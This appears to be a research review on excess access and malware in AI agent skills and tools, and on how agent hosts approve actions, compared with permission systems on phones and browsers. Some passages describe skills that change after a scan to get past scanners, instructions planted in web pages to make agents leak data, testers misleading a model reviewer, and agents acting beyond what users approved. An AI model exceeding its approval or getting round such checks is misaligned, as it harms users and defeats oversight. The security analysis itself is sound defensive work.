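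SkillScope collected 110,046 skills from two marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. It flagged 8,328 of these as possibly over-privileged and confirmed 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312.

That rate depends heavily on how often SkillScope raises false alarms. In a test on 200 skills that the researchers labelled by hand, it found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 clean ones. If it also flagged 6% of clean skills across the marketplaces, nearly 4,000 of the 6,590 flagged skills would be false alarms and the true rate would be about 4%.

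The researchers then checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that 94% of all flags were correct. False alarms must therefore have been much rarer in the marketplaces than in the test, probably because the test's clean skills did more sensitive things than the average marketplace skill. Many marketplace skills are plain guidance. This makes a rate near 9% more believable than 4%, although the researchers were checking their own tool.

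A skill counts as over-privileged if even one of the generated requests triggers an excess action. The program also tests only behaviour that appears in the files or that it can trigger in a run, so it can miss carefully hidden actions.

| Source of the excess action | Skills | Share of 6,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 5,092 | 77% |
| Scripts only | 1,049 | 16% |
| Both | 449 | 7% |

A scanner that reads only code would therefore miss about three quarters of these skills. Wu and colleagues call instructions the main carrier of over-privilege, but instructions account for more of it mostly because skills contain more instructions than code. The first screening marked 15.6% of the actions in instructions as doubtful, only slightly more than the 13.9% in scripts.

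The researchers also sorted the skills by type of excess action. In 55%, the skill ran something beyond the task, such as a command or a database query. In the other 45%, it read, gathered or sent data the task did not need.

SkillScope can also repair a skill by rewriting it so that the excess action runs only when the request calls for it. In tests, this cut over-privileged actions by 88.6%, and the repaired skills still completed every legitimate task. But when the action is in the skill's instructions, the repair is another instruction, and the model decides whether its condition applies. This protection is weaker than Android's checks, which run outside the app, because the model enforcing the condition might itself be misled.

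### Risky patterns and reachable access

Liu and colleagues reported a much higher figure. They searched 31,132 skills for 14 patterns and found at least one in 26.1%. The patterns range from hidden instructions and password theft to unpinned dependencies, which are outside code that a skill fetches without specifying a version. The researchers call all of these vulnerabilities but acknowledge that their method can't reliably separate malicious code from careless code or code that merely could do harm.

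Some of the patterns also occur in a skill's ordinary work. For example, sending data to an outside service matches a pattern, but any skill that connects to such a service has to do it. Among skills for security testing, 67.4% matched a pattern, and Liu and colleagues note that this rate includes both real faults and the normal functions of such tools. They put 5.2% of all skills in their highest severity class, whose patterns they consider strong signs of malicious intent or an immediate risk.

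Pandey and colleagues examined what access a skill could use, whether or not that access was excessive. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub, another large marketplace. A language model read every file in each skill, and a separate model-driven agent ran nearly all of the skills in a sandbox.

| Access found in the skill's files | Share of listings |
|---|---|
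| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Connecting to the network | 31% |
| Reading passwords or keys | 13% |
| At least one of the sensitive kinds | 70% |

During the sandbox runs, only about one listing in twelve ran a shell command. This gap is expected because a single run follows few of the paths a skill allows. The 50% figure is closer to what a user exposes by installing the skill, while one in twelve better reflects an ordinary day of use.

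The researchers left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, and one publisher accounts for 266 of the listings. When they repeated 89 scans, the verdict on whether a skill was hostile stayed the same in 84% of cases. Some of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and the team has not released the underlying reports. The broad finding that most skills can reach something sensitive would hold even with sizeable errors, but the individual percentages are rough.

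### One weather skill, four tests

None of these rates can be compared with the phone figures without a change of definition. For example, a weather skill might install a forecasting package without pinning its version, fetch the forecast through the shell, and email a copy to a colleague every time.

| Test | Published rate | Result for this skill |
|---|---|---|
| Stowaway: requests access that its code doesn't use | 35.8% of Android apps | No result, because a skill doesn't request access |
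| Pandey and colleagues: can reach something sensitive | 70% of listings | Counted |
| Liu and colleagues: contains a risky pattern | 26.1% of skills | Counted |
| SkillScope: does more than the user asked | 9.6% of skills | Counted if a request asks only for the forecast |

The 9.6% therefore does not mean that skills behave better than the Android apps of 2010. Applying Stowaway's test to skills would mean counting everything the agent's session can reach as requested access. Nearly every skill would then fail, since few use all of it.

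The 39% of pre-approval lists that included unneeded tools is also not directly comparable to Stowaway's 35.8%. Only one author in eight wrote such a list, and the agent could use the tools even if they weren't listed.

The closest phone equivalent to SkillScope's figure is probably Pearce and colleagues' work on advertising code. Their figures imply that in about 23% of Android apps, an advertising library needed a permission that the rest of the app did not. Their test covers only advertising and relies on reading code, whereas SkillScope covers every kind of action and observes those actions as the skill runs. Nobody has applied one test to both apps and skills, so the two can't be ranked.

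### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of malicious skills differ by a factor of more than 30. The lowest, 0.16%, comes from a study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, as described by Pandey and colleagues. The team collected 98,380 skills, flagged 4,287 as suspicious after reading their files, ran those in containers with decoy passwords, and confirmed 157 as malicious. The 0.16% is a minimum because the team ran only the suspicious skills, and a malicious skill may do nothing harmful during a test.

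At the high end, Pandey and colleagues' scanner rated 206 listings malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4%. Liu and colleagues put a similar share, 5.2%, in their highest severity class, but both figures come mainly from automated reading of the files.

Two things explain most of the gap. First, about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat in Pandey and colleagues' study were attack tools published openly as skills. A store may not want these, but they don't deceive the people who install them. Second, running a skill rarely confirms a threat found by reading its files. Of the 303 listings flagged as threats from their files, the sandbox run also flagged only 11. At that rate, 5.4% would shrink to about 0.2%, close to the confirmed figure. The true share is probably between 0.2% and 5.4%, since one short run will miss behaviour that needs a particular trigger.

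JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 969 malicious skills in two registries, ClawHub and Skills.sh. The company, which sells software for storing and scanning code, scanned the registries in early 2026 and filtered out many false alarms. It announced the findings on 20 May (JFrog, 2026). JFrog does not give the number of skills it scanned, so the 969 cannot be converted to a percentage or compared with the 157. Its scanner separates malicious skills from suspicious ones, which other counts mix. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* uses "malicious" only where there is high-confidence proof and "suspicious" for behaviour that could be harmless in context.

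JFrog also warns against judging danger by volume. On npm, the JavaScript package registry, one attack in 2025 used eight packages and leaked 83,000 passwords and keys, while another involved about 80,000 packages that carried no direct payload for users. The number of people who installed a malicious skill, and what it took from them, would be better measures of harm than the number of malicious skills, but none of these studies reports either.

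Popularity gives users little protection. On skillsmp, 5.8% of the least-starred skills in the sample showed signs of a threat, compared with 6.6% of the most-starred. On ClawHub, the share fell from 4.6% to 2.0% as downloads rose, though only the least- and most-downloaded groups differed clearly.

### Skills that change after the scan

A scan checks a skill at one moment, and much of what the skill does can change later. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a test by the security firm AIR in June 2026. AIR built a harmless imitation of a malicious skill, placed it on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner that AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated it safe. The skill's own files contained nothing harmful, but they relied on outside material that AIR could change after the scan.

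AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The figure is AIR's own, and a security company benefits from a large one. The weakness exists regardless of the number, because a scanner that checks only the submitted files can't judge material the skill's author writes later.

Real attackers have also relied on later changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) described research by the security company Zenity Labs into attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The download count does not measure the number of victims, because one person or automated system can download a skill many times and some downloads may predate the malicious code.

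Skills from honest authors can have a similar weakness. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that relied on outside packages (99%) included at least one without a fixed version. Whoever controls such a package can change what the skill does without the skill author's involvement. In 75 listings, a dependency pointed to a host that a stranger might be able to take over.

### What the open marketplaces check

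The open marketplaces ask much less of developers than Google Play does.

| Source | Check before listing | Check on access |
|---|---|---|
| skillsmp | No mandatory security review in December 2025; the site now describes an automated scan at installation | Optional list, which nobody compares with the files |
| skills.rest | No mandatory security review in December 2025 | Optional list |
| ClawHub | No documented mandatory review | Optional list, which nobody compares with the files |
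| Official MCP registry | Publisher proves control of a GitHub repository or web domain; no code review | No list of permissions |

The MCP registry's rule establishes who controls a name, much like Google's developer verification, but does not limit access. Skillsmp scans skills at installation, which protects the person installing them but removes nothing from the marketplace. This may be why Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 6.6% of skillsmp listings and 3.6% of ClawHub's. They warn against ranking the two marketplaces because they sampled them differently and ClawHub's rate was 6.3% before they added more of its listings.

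Marketplaces that collect skills from public repositories can also keep listing a skill after its repository is gone. Of the listings that Liu and colleagues gathered in December 2025, 17.3% pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Some of these may have held malicious skills that GitHub or their owners had deleted, in which case the study undercounts malicious skills.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can set strict rules for their own directories, but those rules don't apply to skills from elsewhere. A user installs one by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all support this format, an instruction file with bundled scripts. Google's block on risky sideloaded apps would be hard to replicate for skills because it checks the list of permissions an app requests,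 and skills have no such list. For now, users have to vet skills themselves, and Anthropic's documentation advises them to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the rest thoroughly.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces review risky combinations of access before publishing a skill. In their sample, 628 listings met all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta", which they consider few enough to read by hand. But that is 10% of the sample, and the same share of the 238,180 skills counted in March would be about 24,000, so marketplaces would have to automate most of the review. SkillScope used about 47,000 model tokens for each skill it tested and repaired, and a marketplace could reuse the result until the skill's files changed.

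## Who approves an agent's access, 2025–2026

Open marketplaces do little checking before they list a tool or skill, so the last chance to stop a harmful one often comes when the agent is about to act. At the start of 2026, most hosts left it to the user to decide whether to allow the action. By the end of the year, Anthropic had a second AI model make that decision by default, and OpenAI offered this as an option.

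### Four ways to approve an action

Suppose an agent has fetched a weather forecast and is about to email it to the user's colleague. The host's simplest approach is to show the user the email and wait for a yes or no. Phone users usually approve a kind of access once, but users of an agent host that works this way may have to approve every command.

Users can also give standing approval, for example by clicking "don't ask again" for a mail tool or turning off prompts for a whole session. In Claude Code, they can write rules that approve every command starting with a given word. A skill's author can also pre-approve tools.

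Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes settings that let a company's administrator fix one approval mode for the whole organisation, turn off model approval, or list actions that the agent may never take in that mode, even when an employee asks for them.

Finally, a second model can decide. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's system, which allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without review and sends shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools to a classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about actions flagged by that check. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

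OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. With the Auto-review option, a separate agent judges those requests in place of the user. When Auto-review or Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent why so that the agent can look for a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

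### What the main agents do by default

| Agent | Default | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A model reviews actions in new sessions on individual and Team plans; it asked the user before 14 August | August 2026 |
| Most other Claude apps | A model reviews actions in new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Rollout announced for late October 2026 |
| Codex | Acts freely in its sandbox and asks the user before going beyond it | June 2026 |
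| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asks the user before every action that has a permission setting | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offers no permission settings for the remote browser it controls | June 2026 |

The last three rows come from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), for which Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June. OpenAI may have changed its defaults since then. In August, administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plans still had to turn on model review themselves, and in October the company promised to warn them before changing that.

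The defaults affect many people. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, passed 360,000 GitHub stars in May (Pirch and colleagues), though a star doesn't show that anyone uses the program. In a Stack Overflow survey, 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. These figures measure different things, so they can't be added up to get a total number of users.

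### How often users say yes

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. At the August rate, users refused about one request in 33, compared with one in six on phones. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same kinds of user and prompt both times, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Even OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Measuring attention requires planting a request that should be refused.

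Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers let through, testers refused six that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

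In the test environment, a bad command could not damage the testers' own files, so they had less reason to be careful than developers at work. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the gap is very large, and the fall from 17% to 5% fits Google's early worry about prompt fatigue on Android.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of working developers. It analysed answers from 203 users of coding agents, after discarding 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, rushed, duplicated or suspicious. The survey asked about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that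 could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavy users may still both hear about more incidents and approve more. The survey doesn't support the idea that telling people about the risks makes them check more closely. Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

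### What experienced users do

Experienced Claude Code users are more likely to let the agent run without manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. People who like working this way may be more likely to keep using the product, so the rise doesn't show how much any one person changed.

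Many others kept the prompts but approved commands so broadly that few prompts remained. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly as much because a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules for Python among a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff.

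Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, gives an independent interruption rate of 3.5% to 5.2%, and its users pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

Interrupting an agent is a weak substitute for approving its access, because people mostly interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's data, the most common reasons were to supply technical context or a correction (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the developer survey, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command. An interruption can also come too late, since stopping an agent doesn't recover files it has already sent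 to a stranger.

### Predicting what a user would decide

A model reviewer checks whether an action is safe and fits the request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict how a particular user would answer a permission request. They recruited 205 people in the United States, removed two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to imagine training a personal assistant.

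Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests and 22% of financial ones.

The predictor combined a language model that read the user's past decisions, along with facts such as age and attitude to privacy, and a recommendation system that found what similar users had chosen. The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 people, always on questions they had held back from training. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on the requests where it was most confident, but those made up only 25.9% of the total. Without any record of the user's decisions,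 accuracy fell to 66.9%.

Accuracy hides the kind of error. Participants had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests and refused 2,319, so 1,000 typical requests contain about 693 that the user would grant and 307 that they would refuse. The published error rates then give these results:

| Method | Granted against the user's wish | Refused against the user's wish | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
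| Grant everything | 307 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor without the user's history | 94 | 238 | 0 |
| Predictor with history | 47 | 103 | 0 |
| Predictor, confident cases only | About 15 errors of both kinds | Included at left | 741 |

Granting every request would be right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the predictor without the user's history. But the predictor is better for privacy because it makes less than a third as many unwanted grants. With the user's history, it grants 47 requests in 1,000 that the user would have refused. Such a grant hardly matters if it shares a film preference, but one of the 47 could share a bank account number. Letting the predictor decide only when it is confident leaves about 15 errors, but the user still has to answer three quarters of the prompts.

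These results describe people with firm views, because the test used only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the answers in the full study applied to one occasion only, and a system would still have to ask about those. A correct prediction can also repeat a user's mistake. Participants shared unneeded data 78% of the time when the agent presented it and they wrongly believed the task required it.

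Participants granted less when the agent made mistakes. When it asked only for data it needed, 82.8% chose "always share" at least once and 68% chose "never share" at least once. When it also asked for data it didn't need, those shares were 74.4% and 78.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that noticing a mistake makes some people more cautious. Part of the change comes from people refusing the unneeded items, which the comparison includes. The study also doesn't show how long the caution lasts, because participants answered everything in one sitting.

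### Changing or revoking a grant

A user who becomes more cautious needs a way to revoke access. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that researchers had proposed for letting users set an agent's permissions, including the predictor. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned from each decision to allow or refuse an action but gave users no way to undo that learning.

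The review also found that none of the 21 systems combined little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement.

Commercial agents did better on changing permissions, with exceptions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a user who had let a session read or delete files in a folder could not withdraw that access. A new session started without it, but the old session stayed in the history and still had the access when the user reopened it.

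Michael and Roesner found that the main alternative to frequent prompts was an AI guardrail, a model that checks actions, often with few controls for the user. Codex users could switch this reviewer on or off only for all tools at once. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval", and its log marked the action as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users who chose that setting would reasonably have expected to be asked every time, and they could be sure of stopping the behaviour only by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

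### Relief from prompts, or the last human check

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that frequent prompts make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch off all restrictions, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. As an example of prompting less often, they describe 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and Auto-review checked the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so it stopped to ask a person three times instead of 720.

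Much of the relief from approval requests came from the sandbox, which let 93% of actions run without approval because it limited what they could reach.

Critics object to removing the person from approvals. Hightower (2026), an engineer who writes about building agents, argues that the August change moved the work of catching mistakes from developers to a classifier, though most teams had not adapted the safeguards around their agents. Michael and Roesner warn that AI guardrails offer little transparency and that attackers can adapt to them. An attacker who finds a way past a shared reviewer can also use the same trick on everyone who relies on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that its autonomy doesn't have to grow with its abilities. On that view, the company that sets the default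 is responsible for the result, even if most users would have clicked "approve" anyway.

The companies' own tests support part of the objection. In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user, the one person who would know, had agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, the change is "arguably a regression". Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox.

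Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with model approval. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because it doesn't show how often each kind of session was flagged, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

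Much of the disagreement depends on which user each side has in mind. For people who approve nearly everything, which the usage data suggest is most users, a model reviewer very probably prevents more harm than a prompt before each action. For careful reviewers working on important systems, the evidence favors the prompts, and even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

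Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, so people do object when a question is about something they can judge. In the developer survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. A host could ask users only in cases such as plans, sensitive code changes and ambiguous instructions, and let the sandbox and a model handle the rest.

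Without a person approving each step, users would need a record of the agent's actions to find mistakes afterwards. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

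## What carries over from phones to agents

Users of coding agents refuse about one permission request in 33, while phone users refused about one in six. A gap that large is reason to test the phone comparison before using it for forecasts. One test is whether the phone pattern also appeared on other platforms that let outside developers add software. Researchers have studied several of these, including browsers, Facebook, Zoom and online office accounts.

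### Browser extensions

An extension is a small program that adds features to a web browser. Google's Chrome requires each extension to list its permissions in a manifest, much as Android does for apps, and users traditionally had to accept the whole list to install the extension.

Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, downloaded 136,018 extensions from Chrome's store in December 2019. Using a test similar to Stowaway's, they flagged extensions whose manifest listed a permission their code never used. They flagged 59.2%, compared with 35.8% for Android apps in 2010. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, 12,174 never used it.

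The true rate is probably lower. The researchers read the code without running it, so they could miss functions that an extension puts together while running. Almost 33,000 extensions declared a setting that allows this. Even if the researchers wrongly flagged all of them, about 35% of all extensions would still be over-privileged ((80,470 − 33,000) ÷ 136,018). The count also includes optional permissions, which an extension can request later.

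*A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) found unused permissions in almost half of the extensions it scanned, usually only one or two per extension, as on Android. It didn't count permissions that could do no harm, so the later figure of 59.2% isn't evidence of a trend. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues repeated their own scan after six months and found no change.

*Is this App Safe?* (Chia, Yamamoto and Asokan, 2012) compared permission requests in 2011 across about 1,900 Android apps, 5,943 Chrome extensions and 27,029 Facebook apps. Popular apps requested more permissions on all three platforms. Better-rated apps also requested slightly more, so users couldn't rely on low ratings to identify apps that requested many permissions. On Android and Chrome, developers with their own website requested more too, which is a reason not to assume that known developers request fewer permissions.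 The study didn't examine any code, so popular apps may have requested more because they had more features.

### Facebook before and after its limits

Until April 2015, a Facebook app could ask its user for data about the user's friends, and nobody told the friends. *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications* (Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues) found such requests in more than 10% of popular apps. One app with 270,000 users, working with the data company Cambridge Analytica, collected about 87 million profiles, roughly 320 per user.

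Facebook announced new rules in 2014 and gave developers until 30 April 2015 to comply. Users could now decline individual permissions, and Facebook reviewed apps' requests and withdrew some permissions covering friends' data. *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015), a post on Facebook's developer blog, reports that apps using the new login requested 50% fewer permissions on average than apps using the old one.

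This drop is much larger than the 2% to 6% that followed Android's runtime prompts, but the measurement is weaker. The apps that moved early may have needed less data, and part of the drop came from permissions that no longer existed. Review probably contributed more to the drop than users' new right to refuse, because users still approved the most common permissions more than 97% of the time.

The limits reduced apps' requests for data more reliably than they blocked access to it. Symeonidis and colleagues could still retrieve up to fourteen kinds of information about a user's friends through versions of Facebook's interface that ran until July 2017. They reported this to Facebook and had received no reply by April 2018. That month, Facebook (2018) extended its approval rules to apps that wanted photos, posts, likes and similar data, and banned requests for details such as religious or political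 views. Six months later, after a similar shift from user consent to platform review, Google banned most apps from reading text messages.

### Zoom apps

Goenka, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Watching You Zoom?*, recorded every app in Zoom's marketplace each week from December 2023 to December 2024, as the total grew from 2,438 to 2,893. They conclude that the phone pattern did not recur, because existing apps rarely added permissions. Instead, newer apps requested more permissions than older ones. Of the 409 apps added after May 2024, 125 (31%) requested every kind of access on Zoom's list. Among apps listed in May 2024, the share that requested every kind of viewing access was far lower. The paper gives it as 4%, or 25 apps, but 25 of roughly 2,600 apps is 1%.

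The existing apps were more like phone apps than this conclusion suggests. Of the 2,484 apps present in both May and December, 95 added access to view data and 87 added access to change it. Some apps may have added both, so between 4% and 7% added at least one in seven months. On Android, only about 1.8% of all apps added a dangerous permission each quarter, or 4% over seven months, because most apps weren't updated in any given quarter.

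The main difference is that only two Zoom apps dropped a permission, whereas on Android about six apps did for every ten that added one. Zoom's categories are broad, which hides any growth within a category. Zoom doesn't publish download numbers, so nobody outside the company can test whether popular apps request more permissions.

Some of the newer apps' requests look unnecessary. Note-taking apps were the most likely to request every permission, and 40% of them did. Gong for Zoom Meetings, which records and analyses meetings, asks only for meeting content, while Embra AI Notetaker, a similar app, asks for every permission.

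### Add-ons for office accounts

Add-ons for online accounts are the closest of these platforms to remote MCP servers, because both get their access through scopes. In *Analyzing Excessive Permission Requests in Google Workspace Add-ons*, Wan, Yan and colleagues examined 3,756 add-ons for Google's office software. They had source code for only 228, so their program clicked through each add-on and read its description and tutorials. A language model then judged whether the add-on's features explained the scopes it requested. The program flagged 2,091 add-ons (56%). On 100 add-ons that the researchers had labelled by hand, it missed five of the 66 with excessive permissions and raised no false alarms.

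The most common excess was permission to delete files, which 1,484 add-ons requested without having a feature that used it. Developers often had no alternative, because Google's scope for editing a spreadsheet also allows deleting it. The researchers inspected 50 flagged add-ons and found bundled permissions like this in 30, other overly broad scopes in 20, and unrelated permissions requested by the developer in 12. Some add-ons had more than one of these problems.

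Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* describes a 2026 audit of 2,890 apps for Google Workspace and the code-hosting site GitHub. Offroad, the identity security company that ran the audit, found that 677 apps (23%) requested something beyond their stated function. Its technology chief, Philip Shteyn, said that many of the Google apps among them could have used a narrower scope. Wan and colleagues found that about two thirds of add-ons requested access to all of a user's files instead of only those in use. Google's bundles therefore explain only part of the excess. The 23% and the 56% come from different tests and partly different stores, so they don't show an improvement.

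Offroad also found 206 apps whose publishers' web domains were dead, including 89 whose domains anyone could buy. A buyer might be able to take over the app through account recovery and inherit the access users had approved. Google and GitHub responded, but neither treated the findings as a security flaw that needed immediate action.

In May 2025, Google began letting users of some Workspace add-ons approve scopes one by one (Google, 2025). Android had made a similar change ten years earlier. Users still can't allow editing and refuse deletion when a single scope covers both.

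### Three similarities and how far to trust them

Developers asked for more access than they needed on every platform that researchers tested. Extra access had few drawbacks for them, and a missing permission could break their product. Both conditions hold for most MCP servers, since a broad token is easier to obtain than a limited one. Forecasts can therefore start by assuming that broad access will remain common wherever a store or host doesn't discourage it, for example through review. This is the best-supported part of the comparison between phones and agents.

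Users rarely refused permission requests on any platform where researchers or companies counted their decisions. A forecast should not rely on users to reduce access, even if hosts word their prompts better. Facebook's experience and Google's ban on apps reading texts both suggest that developers respond more to review.

The tendency of popular products to have more access is less certain to carry over. It held on Android, Chrome and Facebook in 2011, and popular MCP servers make more kinds of sensitive calls. Among Google Sheets add-ons, 81% of those with over a million installs had excessive permissions, compared with 75% of the least-installed. For Google Drive, the share was 28% among the most popular add-ons and 43% among the least-installed. Popular agent tools will probably have more access than obscure ones, but it is hard to predict how much of it will be unnecessary.

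### No system checks every call

Android applies the same permission checks to every app. Huang and colleagues point out that MCP has no equivalent, so each server's developer writes the authorization checks. A common check would also be hard to design, because agent tools offer actions that operating systems don't define, such as approving an invoice.

Some hosts confine their tools, but the quality varies. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents that people run on their own machines. In all four, the code that restricted file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-handling code is therefore well placed to bypass the file restrictions.

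The phone measures with evidence that they reduced harm relied on the operating system to enforce them, so their results carry over only to agent hosts that enforce limits with a sandbox or similar barrier. Forecasts should treat these hosts separately, because an average across all agents would hide the difference.

### Many stores, and no common ban list

Google Play supplied 87% of Android installs in 2019, so its rules reached most users. No agent marketplace has a comparable position, and a user can install a skill by copying a folder.

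When browser stores don't coordinate removals, malware taken down from one can remain available in another. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) used a matching service that had linked about 6,000 extensions in Chrome's store to their versions in Microsoft's Edge store. Google had removed 79 of the Chrome versions as malware, and 43 of the matching Edge versions had also been taken down. By comparing code, the researchers confirmed that 11 malicious extensions were still available on Edge in March 2025, on average 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions. These 11 extensions had almost 134,000 users.

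The developers had already published in both stores, so they had not moved to escape a ban. In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious, and Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day, which suggests that it lacked information more than willingness to act. A shared list of banned tools could be an easy remedy for agent marketplaces too.

A strict rule in only one agent marketplace will probably reduce excessive access there but have much less effect on excessive access across all marketplaces. A rule that a large host applies to every tool, whatever its source, would be harder to avoid.

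### The model chooses the action

An app's code determines what the app can do, so a reviewer can learn a lot by reading it. An agent's actions depend on the model instead. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted outside text into the same context.

Developers added permission requests to phone apps by publishing new versions. An agent may start using more of the access it already has when the company behind its model updates the model, even if no tool has changed. Offroad found 49 AI-powered apps with broad permission to change data, and the consent screen doesn't show users how much the model will decide for itself.

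Counting the permissions that tools request will predict agents' behaviour less well than it predicted apps' behaviour. Forecasting data flows or harm requires records of what agents did, which few studies have.

### Access combines across tools

Suppose an agent has five tools. Three read private data from the user's mail, calendar and documents, and the other two send data out, one to web addresses and one to a chat service. Data from any of the first three can leave through either of the other two, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible leak paths.

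A reviewer checking each tool separately would see that the calendar tool can read events but can't send anything, and that the chat tool posts the text it receives but reads nothing private. All five tools could pass this review, and all six paths would remain.

| Change to the agent's tools | Tools that read private data | Tools that send data out | Possible leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 6 |
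| Remove one reading tool | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Remove one sending tool | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Double both kinds | 6 | 4 | 24 |

Data leaks through a path only if something leads the model to use it, such as an instruction planted in a web page. A host could guard all six paths with one rule, which is to ask the user before running any sending tool in a session where the model has already read private data.

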